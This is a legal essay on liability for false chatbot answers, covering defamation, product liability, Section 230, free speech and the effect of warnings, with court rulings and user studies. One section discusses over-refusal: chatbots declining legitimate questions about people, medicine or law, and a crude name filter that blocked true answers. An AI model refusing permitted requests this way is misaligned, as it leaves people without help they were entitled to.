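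That last reason leaves some room for a different result in other cases. Few people would expect a technology company to pay 100,000 yuan over a wrong description of a campus, but an Air Canada customer could easily believe that the airline refunded part of a bereavement fare. A shop that sets up a chatbot to negotiate prices might also be using it to communicate its own decisions. The ruling is therefore easier to reconcile with *Moffatt* and the German cases than it first appears, especially as those cases concerned statements of fact and not a new promise.

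The judges gave four reasons for applying a fault rule instead of strict product liability:

- A generative AI service has no single specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
- The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in itself.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the service will generate.
- Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

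The first reason applies best to a general-purpose chatbot like the one Liang used. It applies less well to a retailer's chatbot that advises customers on roof tanks, which has a fairly specific use and whose answers about loads an engineer could test against the correct ones. The third reason is hard to reconcile with the Munich order, which relied on Google's control over its algorithms. But a provider can influence how often its chatbot is wrong without being able to predict a particular error, and that kind of control supports a duty to try to prevent errors more strongly than a duty to succeed.

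The Hangzhou judges then defined what a careful provider must do. It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must tell users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, and warn them immediately in specific situations where important interests are at stake. It must also use common industry techniques to make answers more accurate, such as retrieval, in which the program looks up documents before it replies. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comment accompanies Song and Wu's report, explains that the first duty is to achieve a result, so a single prohibited output puts the provider at fault, while the duty on accuracy only requires the provider to use reasonable means.

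The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval. The judges found that it was not at fault. They also found that the false information had not materially affected any decision about where to apply, and Liang offered no evidence of a missed application or any other loss. The judges dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

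This claim was so weak that a court could have rejected it under almost any rule. The discussion of fault matters more for future cases. The judges stressed that because Liang alleged a purely economic loss, they could not infer a wrong from the loss alone. The neighbour's broken leg would remove that obstacle, although he would apparently still have to prove fault. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, defended the fault rule in a comment published alongside the report. She argued that strict liability so early in the technology's development could have a chilling effect, whereas judges can adjust a standard of care as the technology changes.

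### The new European directive

The European Union has chosen differently, at least for software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive that the Court of Justice applied to the horseradish tip in *VI v KRONE* (2021). That judgment quotes the old definition of a product, which covered "all movables" and electricity. The new definition expressly adds software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the directive's recitals (its opening explanatory notes) mention AI systems by name. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The chatbot on the retailer's website is therefore a product, unlike the *Kronen-Zeitung* column.

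The recital that mentions AI systems also states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. An e-book with the horseradish tip would still fall outside the directive. It is unclear whether a chatbot that generates the same tip is defective or has merely supplied information.

The company could argue that the user, like the newspaper's reader, is harmed only because she reads the answer and acts on it. If every false answer were a defect in the software, the exclusion of information would mean very little for chatbots, and a company whose program accurately summarised the column would be liable although the newspaper was not. The injured person could reply that the recital's examples are files whose content is already fixed, while the chatbot's sentence did not exist until the program ran, and that, according to the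 recital, software can cause damage through its execution.

A court could separate the two situations by asking where the mistake arose. The information was wrong if the chatbot accurately repeated an error from a source, but the software was at fault if it changed "minutes" to "hours" or approved a load without calculating it. This test would resemble the Munich judges' distinction between an overview that repeats its sources and one that invents a claim. It would be more lenient than *Brocklesby*, which held the chart publisher liable for the government's error. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the recital in a case about a chatbot.

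A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how the maker presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and the effect of any ability to learn after its release. The neighbour would have to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but he would not have to prove carelessness.

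Several rules would make that easier for him. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the judge must presume that the product was defective. The judge must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, showing that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely can be enough. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

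In AI cases, these procedural rules may matter as much as the definition of a product. A European claimant with a physical injury could ask for the company's test results, including how often its chatbot approved loads without the necessary measurements. The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence. Hallucination is probably too well known for it to succeed often.

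Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so the 1985 rules and *KRONE* will still govern older ones. Under the recitals, a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, counts as a new release. Developers change their models often, so courts may have to decide which updates are substantial. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

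### Losses that fall outside

Even if a false answer can be a defect, product liability covers only some of the harm it does. The directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for professional purposes, and to data used even partly for professional purposes. A recital adds that purely economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Only natural persons can claim, so a firm like Wolf River Electric could not use the directive. American strict liability for products also mainly covers physical harm to people and their property.

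The neighbour's medical costs and lost wages therefore qualify, and so does the homeowner's damaged garage. Her $2,000 fine does not, because it did not result from an injury or damage to property. Orrin's lost jobs do not qualify either. If he were diagnosed with depression, he might have a European claim for the illness, but not for losing customers who believed he was a fraudster.

One reason for the limit is Cardozo's concern about liability to an unlimited number of readers, which would be even stronger if readers didn't have to prove carelessness. Another is that the risk of financial loss is easier to allocate by contract than the risk of physical injury. The second reason is weaker for someone like Orrin, who has no contract with the retailer or the developer.

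American judges have spent sixty years deciding how much fault a defamation claimant must prove, to protect true speech as well as false. If Orrin could call the sentence about his conviction a product defect and recover without proving fault, he would avoid those requirements. A court would probably apply them anyway, because they are constitutional. Volokh's proposal avoids this problem because he uses the idea of an alternative design to prove negligence within a libel suit rather than to replace the suit.

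### Bills in the US Congress

A bill by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would remove most of these limits. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, says the bill would classify AI systems as products. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* goes further than the European directive by including "financial or reputational injury" in its definition of harm, so Orrin and the homeowner could both sue under it.

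Claimants could sue the developer on four grounds. The first three are that it took too little care over the design, that it took too little care over instructions and warnings, and that the product did not match an express promise. The fourth is that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, which would make the developer liable even if it had taken all possible care. A claimant who alleges careless design would normally have to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The definition of "design" covers the choice of training data and even unexpected behaviour, so a developer could not escape liability by proving that nobody had planned the false answers.

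The bill is less clear about how strict liability would work for a false statement. It does not define "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase courts developed for products like lawnmowers, so a judge would have to decide whether a chatbot can be unreasonably dangerous to someone's reputation. The bill's findings state that its rules would not implicate expressive speech. That is hard to reconcile with liability for reputational injury, which usually comes from something people read or hear. A developer would certainly raise the First Amendment.

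| Loss in the homeowner's case | US strict product liability | EU Directive 2024/2853 | AI LEAD Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's broken leg | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The damaged garage | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The $2,000 fine | Generally not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Orrin's lost jobs | Generally not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The table shows only which losses count. In every column, the claimant would still have to persuade a court that a defect or another breach caused the false answer. Under existing American law, the claimant would also have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product.

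Congress has not passed the bill. PolicyRisk's legislative summary, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026, and there is no sign of a vote since. Other federal bills deal with chatbots more narrowly. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes the CHATBOT Act, which would bar companies from letting a chatbot imply that it holds a professional licence and would allow private lawsuits. By 3 August it had only been introduced. On 29 June the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a package that would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI systems and restrict advice presented as coming from licensed professionals. Neither bill would help the neighbour, whose injury came from a plain mistake about a roof.

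## The case for leaving responsibility with the reader

The fifth answer is that the retailer gave the homeowner a starting point, which she should have checked before she dismissed a builder or put a tonne of water on her garage.

The argument is that only the user knows how much depends on a chatbot's answer, so only she can judge how carefully to check it. The same question about permits may come from someone who is merely curious, who loses nothing if the answer is wrong, or from someone who has already ordered a tank, who loses $2,000. Checking the answer about a permit takes one call to the town hall. If the company had to pay for errors, it would have to treat every answer as if someone were about to act on it, and all its customers would bear the cost.

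AI companies have used versions of this argument in court. In *Walters*, OpenAI cited a warning in its terms of use that people should take care with ChatGPT's output, "particularly in high-stakes contexts", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Google told the Munich judges that users could check the links. The James Madison Institute holds only part of the position. It would leave most decisions about what chatbots say to the market, where users and competitors can "reward or punish those choices", but it still accepts some defamation claims.

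Eugene Volokh, who mostly favours liability, describes what he considers perhaps the best argument for immunity in *The First Stab Theory*, a section of his draft on The Volokh Conspiracy. On this argument, a chatbot's answer can be "a valuable first stab at the user's research", which the user then follows up. The law already protects some statements that others will follow up. Someone who suspects the parents next door of beating their children can tell the police without fear of a lawsuit, even if the report is careless, because the police will investigate before they act.

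Volokh replies that many users don't investigate. He imagines a search that wrongly reports a malpractice finding against a Dr Jane Schmane. A prospective patient has plenty of other doctors to choose from, so she loses almost nothing by moving on without checking, but enough patients like her can ruin the practice. The homeowner was in the same position when she dropped Dale Orrin. She may well be the best judge of how much checking is worth to her, but that judgment doesn't count the harm to him, so she can't be trusted to check enough to protect him. People reported to the police also have protections that Orrin lacked, such as penalties for deliberate lies and a hearing at which they can answer the accusation.

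The argument therefore works best for losses that fall on the reader herself. It is quite strong for the fine, weaker for the roof, because she would have needed an engineer to check the load, and does not apply to the neighbour.

### Answers that companies might stop giving

Suppose another customer asks the retailer's chatbot about a builder who does have a fraud conviction. A true answer could save her thousands of dollars but would earn the retailer nothing, while a false answer about Orrin could bring a lawsuit. A company that pays for its harmful errors but gains little from its true answers has a reason to decline both questions, and nobody will sue it for failing to warn her. The same applies when a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give, or a parent asks whether two medicines are safe together. People who cannot afford a lawyer or a doctor would lose the most if companies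 declined such questions.

In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, another section of the draft, Volokh expects companies to err on the side of limiting output that names real people. He compares them with a reporter, who can protect himself by taking extra care over one story and who knows that a senator would have to prove actual malice. A program probably can't take such care over each reply, and it might not reliably distinguish public figures from private ones, so it could give blander answers about senators too. The second point is weaker now because current models seldom fail to recognise a senator, though the line between public and private figures is still unclear for people like James Keene. Volokh also worries about competition, because OpenAI can afford good lawyers and libel insurance but a new rival may not be able to.

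Glyn Moody makes a more drastic prediction in Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). If higher courts uphold the Munich order, Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany and keep its search engine. A chatbot company has little to offer without its answers, so it might leave any country whose courts follow the Munich order.

There is little evidence for these predictions, and Google offered the Munich judges none. One episode gives the predictions some support. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The block also prevented true answers about Hood, who had helped to expose the bribery, and about anyone else with his name. It affected only a handful of names,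 but it shows that a company may choose a much cruder filter than the one Volokh proposes. The clinic in the Hamm case, however, used a narrower filter and kept its chatbot.

Nobody seems to have measured how many useful answers about people, medicine or law have been lost because of liability. Measuring this would be difficult because companies also program chatbots to decline such questions to avoid hurting users or attracting bad publicity. A researcher could put the same questions to the same model in countries with different rules, or compare its answers before and after a ruling like the one in Munich. She would have to count only the refusals that replaced a correct answer. A refusal by the retailer's chatbot to discuss Orrin's criminal record, for example, would not count, because the chatbot had no means of looking it up.

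A company also faces less pressure to refuse to answer under negligence than under strict liability, because it can go on answering if it takes reasonable precautions. Volokh concedes that even a successful defence is expensive. But makers of other products face the same problem, and he quotes Justice White's remark that other businesses "must pay for the damage they cause as a cost of doing business".

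### What Section 230 protects

American law already leaves responsibility for some false statements with the people who write and read them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone writes on Facebook that Orrin is a fraudster, Orrin can sue the writer but generally not Meta, even if he has told Meta that the post is false.

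The word "another" is the difficulty for chatbots. The Act defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company whose program composed the sentence about Orrin seems to fit that definition, which would make the company itself the source of the information. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, took this view in 2023, according to the Reason magazine article *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026). The technology policy scholar Matt Perault published *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* in 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that chatbots would fall outside the law's protection, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

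A company could answer that its model only recombines what other people wrote. Volokh responds to this argument in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. A blogger who pastes someone else's post into his own blog is immune, but one who builds a new accusation out of single words from many pages is not, and Volokh thinks an AI company is like the second blogger. He adds that Section 230 at least in theory leaves the victim an author to sue, while immunity for a chatbot would leave Orrin with nobody to sue. The law professor Jess Miers argued in March 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, but by early 2026 she was telling Brown that AI companies are "at least partial 'creators'" of the output, which puts them outside Section 230's protection.

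The best argument on the other side concerns summaries. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Google was immune from liability for showing an extract from a web page in its search results. If Google may display three lines of a newspaper report, it seems odd that it should lose its immunity for accurately condensing them into one. Derek Bambauer, another law professor, distinguishes programs that repackage existing content from those that produce new meaning, and Volokh accepts that an accurate summary may still be immune. The argument holds only if the summary is accurate. Courts ask whether a company "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful, and a company whose program turns "charged with fraud" into "convicted of fraud" has done so.

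Under this approach, a company's protection would depend on how it built its system. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* compares models that write freely, models that look up documents first, and systems that only quote, which have the best claim to immunity. A quote-only system would invent less, but it could not combine two sources or explain a statute in plain English. Henderson and his co-authors therefore warn judges to consider which designs they encourage, and oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability.

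### Section 230 in the courts

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generated text. The closest ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, where people who had lost money in a fraud involving Chinese penny stocks alleged that the fraudsters had used a Meta tool to generate text and images for their Facebook and Instagram ads. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording "without the inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over similar ads, because the claimants complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads.

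The claimants' victory in *Bouck* lasted less than three months. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) explains that they had escaped Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself helped make the false statements. That turned their case into one about false statements that lead people to buy shares, and a federal law bars class actions of that kind under state law. Seeborg dismissed the case in June. His reasoning on Section 230 still supports claimants like Orrin, though it doesn't bind other judges and he was assuming the allegations were true.

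Defendants have relied on Section 230 less than one might expect. Google left it out of its motion against Starbuck. OpenAI did raise it, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, in its answer to the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that courts had handled most of the early chatbot cases under ordinary rules on defamation, negligence and defective products, without needing Section 230. Companies may also avoid raising it because they would rather leave the question open than risk a ruling against them.

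In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 immunity (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticises the decision because it makes early dismissal harder. An AI company denied immunity, even one with a good defence, would usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before a higher court could decide whether it had been immune from the beginning.

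Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). Brown thinks such a blanket exclusion would be a mistake because some cases depend on what the user did and smaller companies might withdraw useful tools.

### Free speech and the right to listen

The First Amendment limits government restrictions on speech and, since *Sullivan*, damages for defamation. Scholars who want it to cover chatbots disagree about whose speech the output is. Salib (2024) reports that some would give rights to sufficiently complex AI systems, while others attribute the speech to the programmers, the companies or the users.

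The most persuasive version rests on the reader's rights, whether or not the speaker has any. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson rely partly on the companies' rights but put more weight on users' rights to listen and to create their own speech. Volokh gives a precedent in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*. The US Post Office used to hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1965 because it interfered with the rights of American readers, without deciding whether foreign governments had any. Likewise, the homeowner could have a right to read a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot has no rights.

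In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib rejects this approach entirely. He fears that constitutional protection would obstruct safety rules for powerful AI systems. Opponents of protection also argue that developers don't want their systems to communicate a particular message, because a chatbot is meant to be able to say nearly anything. Lawfare answers that developers train their models to favour some kinds of content over others, so the output partly reflects their outlook. That applies to a chatbot's tone on politics, but hardly to Orrin's conviction, which reflects nobody's outlook.

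According to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, Judge Conway was "not prepared" in *Garcia* to call a chatbot's output speech at that stage, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. *The Listener's First Amendment* objects that this gave the company a right based on "speech the court would not yet call speech". It argues that judges should start with the human audience, but acknowledges that they would then need to limit the right, or it would override the regulation of every product that produces words.

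Relying on listeners also lets companies avoid a contradiction. A company that uses Section 230 has to argue that the information came from someone else, but if it claims freedom of speech for itself, it has to argue that the output is its own expression. Miers's description of chatbots as systems that express their developers' editorial choices supports the free speech argument but undermines the Section 230 argument.

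Even if the constitutional argument succeeded completely, it would help the retailer little. Volokh thinks AI output should have as much protection as the New York Times, but under *Gertz* a private person like Orrin can sue even a newspaper for carelessness. The homeowner had an interest in learning about local builders, but none in reading that an honest one was a criminal. Her right as a listener could protect that falsehood only indirectly, if punishing it would also suppress true answers. The constitutional argument therefore depends on the same missing evidence about refusals.

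### Invented, copied and provoked falsehoods

How much responsibility a reader should bear depends on where the falsehood came from. If the model invented it, the reader has no source to check. The homeowner would have had to search court records and conclude from an empty search that no record existed. Section 230 also offers the weakest defence here. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the "remix" defence should fail if the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist before. Orrin could find that hard to prove because the developer has the billions of pages of training text and he does not, so a judge might reasonably ask the developer to produce the source.

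Suppose a local newspaper had wrongly reported that Orrin had a fraud conviction, and the chatbot repeated the report accurately with a link. The company's case is much better, because Section 230 may apply and Orrin can sue the newspaper or ask it for a correction. Yet telling the homeowner to check would not have helped him, because she would have opened the link and found a report that seemed to confirm the accusation. The reason to excuse the company is that someone else wrote the falsehood. That reason largely disappears if the chatbot gives no source, since neither Orrin nor the homeowner would know whom to blame.

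In other cases the user steers the model into the falsehood. If the homeowner had bypassed the chatbot's safeguards to make it call Orrin a crook and then sent the text to her friends, she would be the obvious person to sue. Miers told Brown that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" when they have reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately circumvents them. An ordinary leading question is different, because a company can expect such questions and test its chatbot on them. For example, someone who has heard a rumour may innocently ask what Orrin's conviction was for.

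Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators. *Bouck* already gives that idea some support, because the fraudsters' part in the ads did not cancel Meta's. But the people who lost money in *Bouck* had not typed the prompts, whereas Google says Starbuck himself provoked the falsehoods he is complaining about.

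## Whether a warning changes what was said or who must check it

The line under the retailer's chat window read "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." A warning like this could affect a legal claim in four ways, and it may have one of these effects without any of the others. It could mean that the retailer never put the sentence about Dale Orrin forward as true. It could lead a reasonable reader to understand only that Orrin might have a conviction. It could make it unreasonable for the homeowner to rely on the sentence without checking it. Or it could fulfill a duty to warn people about a danger.

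| What the warning might do | Whose claim it would weaken | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the assertion | Orrin's for defamation, the homeowner's for misrepresentation | Claims that the company was careless in offering the chatbot, or that the chatbot was defective |
| Lower what a reasonable reader takes from it | Orrin's for defamation | Orrin's claim, if readers would still think a conviction likely |
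| Defeat reliance | The homeowner's for the fine, and the neighbour's under the rule on careless information | Orrin's claim, and claims about a defective product |
| Discharge a duty to warn | The homeowner's and the neighbour's, if they complain of a missing warning | Claims about the chatbot's design |

### Caveats and rumours

A heading such as "A short story" cancels the assertions below it, but a general admission of error does not. In 1965 the philosopher D. C. Makinson discussed an author who writes in her preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. She still asserts every sentence in it, and a reader who finds a false one can hold her responsible for it. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is much like that preface, because it applies to every answer without withdrawing any of them.

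A disclaimer can remove a duty of care without withdrawing the assertion. In *Hedley Byrne*, the heading on the bank's letter defeated the claim for carelessness, but the bank had still vouched for its client. If the bank had known the client was not sound, the heading would not have protected it from a claim for fraud.

Under an old rule about caveats in defamation law, someone who writes "There is a rumour that Dale Orrin was convicted of fraud" is liable as if he had written that Orrin was convicted. If he uses truth as a defence, he has to prove the conviction, not the existence of the rumour. Lord Devlin explained in *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964) that libel law treats hearsay like a direct statement. Otherwise anyone could safely spread an accusation by attributing it to someone else.

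Mark Walters's lawyer relied on this idea in his suit against OpenAI. Monroe (2025), in *Plaintiff’s Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, compares the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The comparison is too kind to the company in one respect, because the gossip attaches her caveat to one accusation, whereas the disclaimer under a chat window covers every answer, from recipes to criminal records, and so gives the reader less reason to doubt the accusation in particular. But a rumour also suggests that somebody had grounds for it, and a reader who knew that a program had probably made the story up would not have that reason to believe it. A warning that read "This program often invents criminal convictions" might therefore remove a reason for belief that a gossip's caveat leaves in place.

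Some cautious wording can still protect a defendant under this rule. The newspapers in *Lewis* reported that the police fraud squad was investigating a company, and the House of Lords held that an ordinary reader would not infer from this that the company was guilty. Monroe makes a similar point about the cases OpenAI cited. In one, the defendant predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud. In another, a consumer organisation advised caution in dealing with the claimant. Both defendants hedged the statement itself, whereas ChatGPT made its accusations without qualification and OpenAI put its warning elsewhere. Monroe also cites *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 Georgia decision under which calling a book a novel does not protect its publisher if readers could reasonably take a passage to describe a real person.

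Even a warning that makes readers doubtful may not help Orrin much, because a customer, like the patient in Volokh's example, loses so little by going elsewhere. Suppose hiring a fraudster would cost the homeowner $20,000, and finding another builder would cost her $200 in time and trouble. She is then better off dropping Orrin whenever she puts the chance of a conviction above 1%, so he would still lose the job if a warning cut her confidence from 95% to 50%. The same drop in confidence could easily save her the $2,000 fine, though, because at even odds a call to the town hall is worth making.

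### Georgia and Munich

In *Walters*, Judge Cason applied the test from *Smith v. Stewart*, asking whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts. She concluded that a reader in the position of Riehl, the journalist, could not. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the reasons Riehl had to doubt the output. He had first pasted parts of the legal complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents on the internet. He kept trying, and it then produced the false accusation.

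Some of these warnings were far more specific than a line under the chat window. If a program has just reported that it can't open a document, its user has good reason to distrust its summary of that document. But one warning came too late to help Riehl when he first read the accusation, though it could have helped him reject it afterwards. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, ChatGPT mentioned that its knowledge ended in September 2021 only when Riehl went on to ask for news reports about the case.

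Riehl's testimony is less clear than Cason's ruling suggests. Monroe quotes him as calling the accusations "very convincing" and saying that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Riehl also testified that he did not believe ChatGPT lacked internet access, because its other statements implied that it had access. He learned that the accusations were false only when he spoke to the foundation's founder. One side's lawyer chose these passages, but if they are representative, the warnings led Riehl to check the accusations without first making him disbelieve them.

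Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output stated facts "without attempting to verify it", in the passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog. But a reader can only try to verify a statement if she takes it to be a claim. If she reads that a colleague has embezzled money and decides to look into it, she has understood the sentence as an accusation of fact, even though she has not yet accepted it.

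The Munich court, LG München I, took roughly this view. Google argued that users could see from the links that an overview rested on other people's pages, and that they knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court accepted that this might be so, but held that whoever makes a false statement is normally still responsible for it even if readers could disprove it by further research. German courts apply the same principle to newspaper headlines. If a headline makes a complete and false statement about someone, the publisher is liable to that person even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The overview was also complete in itself and gave no indication that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

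LG München I added that an overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check all the links anyway. This is a good argument when checking an answer takes as much work as finding it from scratch, as it would with Orrin's criminal record, but it is weaker when the answer is hard to find and easy to confirm. For example, a chatbot that gave the homeowner the number of the right building code clause would save her time even if she then had to read it.

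Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from what users saw on the screen and which reader each court had in mind. The overviews carried the label "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI), and a user had to open a menu to find out more. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and had his own experience to draw on. The Munich judges asked what an unbiased and sensible public would understand, while Cason asked what a person with Riehl's experience would. Most of her reasons would not have applied to an ordinary searcher reading the Munich overviews, and the Munich judges could not have written that nothing hinted at unreliability if they had been considering Riehl's session.

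They would still have had the argument about headlines, and here the two courts seem to disagree. Cason accepted that OpenAI's warnings left the reader responsible for checking, while the Munich judges would not let Google shift that responsibility to readers at the expense of the company described. Goldman observes on his blog that if disclaimers alone were enough to defeat a defamation claim, suits of this kind would be "moot". Nearly every chatbot carries a disclaimer, so this is a good reason to read *Walters* narrowly. AEI approves of the outcome in *Walters* partly because it encourages journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them, but a homeowner choosing a builder doesn't have a journalist's professional duty to check.

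### Reliance, consent and the duty to warn

A warning is most likely to succeed against the homeowner's own claim. Heller's disclaimer worked in *Hedley Byrne* because one business was disclaiming responsibility to another for a particular letter. English judges have been less willing to enforce disclaimers against consumers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, which showed the buyer his report. He saw that the chimney breasts were gone but did not check whether the chimney above still had support. The chimney later fell through the ceiling. The lender's paperwork disclaimed all responsibility for the report, but the House of Lords held that it was not fair and reasonable to let the surveyor rely on this. The buyer had paid for the valuation, and the surveyor knew that people buying cheaper houses rarely commissioned a second survey.

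The homeowner paid nothing for her answer and could have confirmed the permit rule with one call, so the retailer's warning is more likely to be effective than the surveyor's. It is less helpful about the roof, because she could not tell from "Check important information" that the answer depended on joists nobody had measured, or that she would need an engineer to check it.

Companies also put warnings in their terms of use. OpenAI, in terms quoted by AEI, tells users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth" and to evaluate its accuracy themselves. A user who accepts terms like these may give up part of her own claim, subject to consumer protection law, but she and the company can't waive Orrin's claim by contract because he never agreed to the terms. At most, the terms could require the homeowner to reimburse the company for whatever Orrin recovered, without affecting his right to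 sue.

A warning can still affect Orrin's case as evidence. If the homeowner had read it and disbelieved the sentence about him, she would have hired him and he would have lost nothing. The American rule on careless information that causes physical harm requires that somebody reasonably acted on the information. A warning that made the homeowner's reliance unreasonable could therefore defeat the neighbour's claim under that rule, although he never saw the chat window and could not have checked anything. This is one reason he might prefer to argue that the chatbot was a defective product.

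In that argument, the question would be whether the company gave an adequate warning. A label that read "Ladders can be dangerous" would not replace one that gave the maximum load. For the roof, a comparably specific warning would be that the answer does not account for the joists. The Hangzhou Internet Court similarly required providers to give an immediate warning wherever important interests are at stake, as well as a general notice. American product law generally does not accept a warning in place of a safer design that was reasonably available. If the chatbot could have asked about the joists, a warning that it had not asked may not be enough.

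General warnings counted for more in Georgia. Loeb & Loeb report that Cason treated them as evidence that OpenAI had taken care, and as a reason Riehl could not have taken the accusation as fact. Walters's lawyer, Monroe, argued instead that a company which constantly warns of false output must know that it is circulating falsehoods. He pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI had reason to think this particular answer was probably false, not just that some answers are. That is the right test for actual malice, but the same reasoning suggests that a general warning is too broad to show users which sentence to doubt.

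### What readers do with warnings

Google argued in Munich that users can check. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examines whether they do, using 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

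These figures don't prove that summaries discourage checking. Google produces summaries more often for questions, and someone with a simple question may not need another page. The researchers also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some users may have seen different text. The 1% figure is harder to explain in other ways because it doesn't depend on a comparison between pages, but it counts only the first three links in each summary. It also doesn't measure how often people check when they have money at stake.

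People check much more when an experiment gives them the tools to do so. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, links and a search box. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Participants who saw no information about the AI's uncertainty opened a link on 56% of the questions but still accepted about half of the wrong answers. One participant reported checking carefully through web searches but got only half of the questions right. This is a problem for the view that the reader should have checked, because a careful reader without expert knowledge may check and still be wrong.

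The other three groups saw how uncertain the AI was, either as one score for the whole answer, step by step through its reasoning, or word by word. The step-by-step display reduced link-opening from 56% to 32% and web searches from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants thought they could judge the answer from the display. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% of cases to 73%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant difference. More detail about the AI's uncertainty did not make people more careful.

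A plain hedge worked better in an earlier experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested 404 people on medical questions. When the AI's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as the one in the title, participants relied less on wrong answers and got more questions right. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports a similar result. The researchers varied how confident an AI's explanations sounded, then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's actual confidence. In those cases, people's trust in an answer better predicted whether it was correct, for all three models tested.

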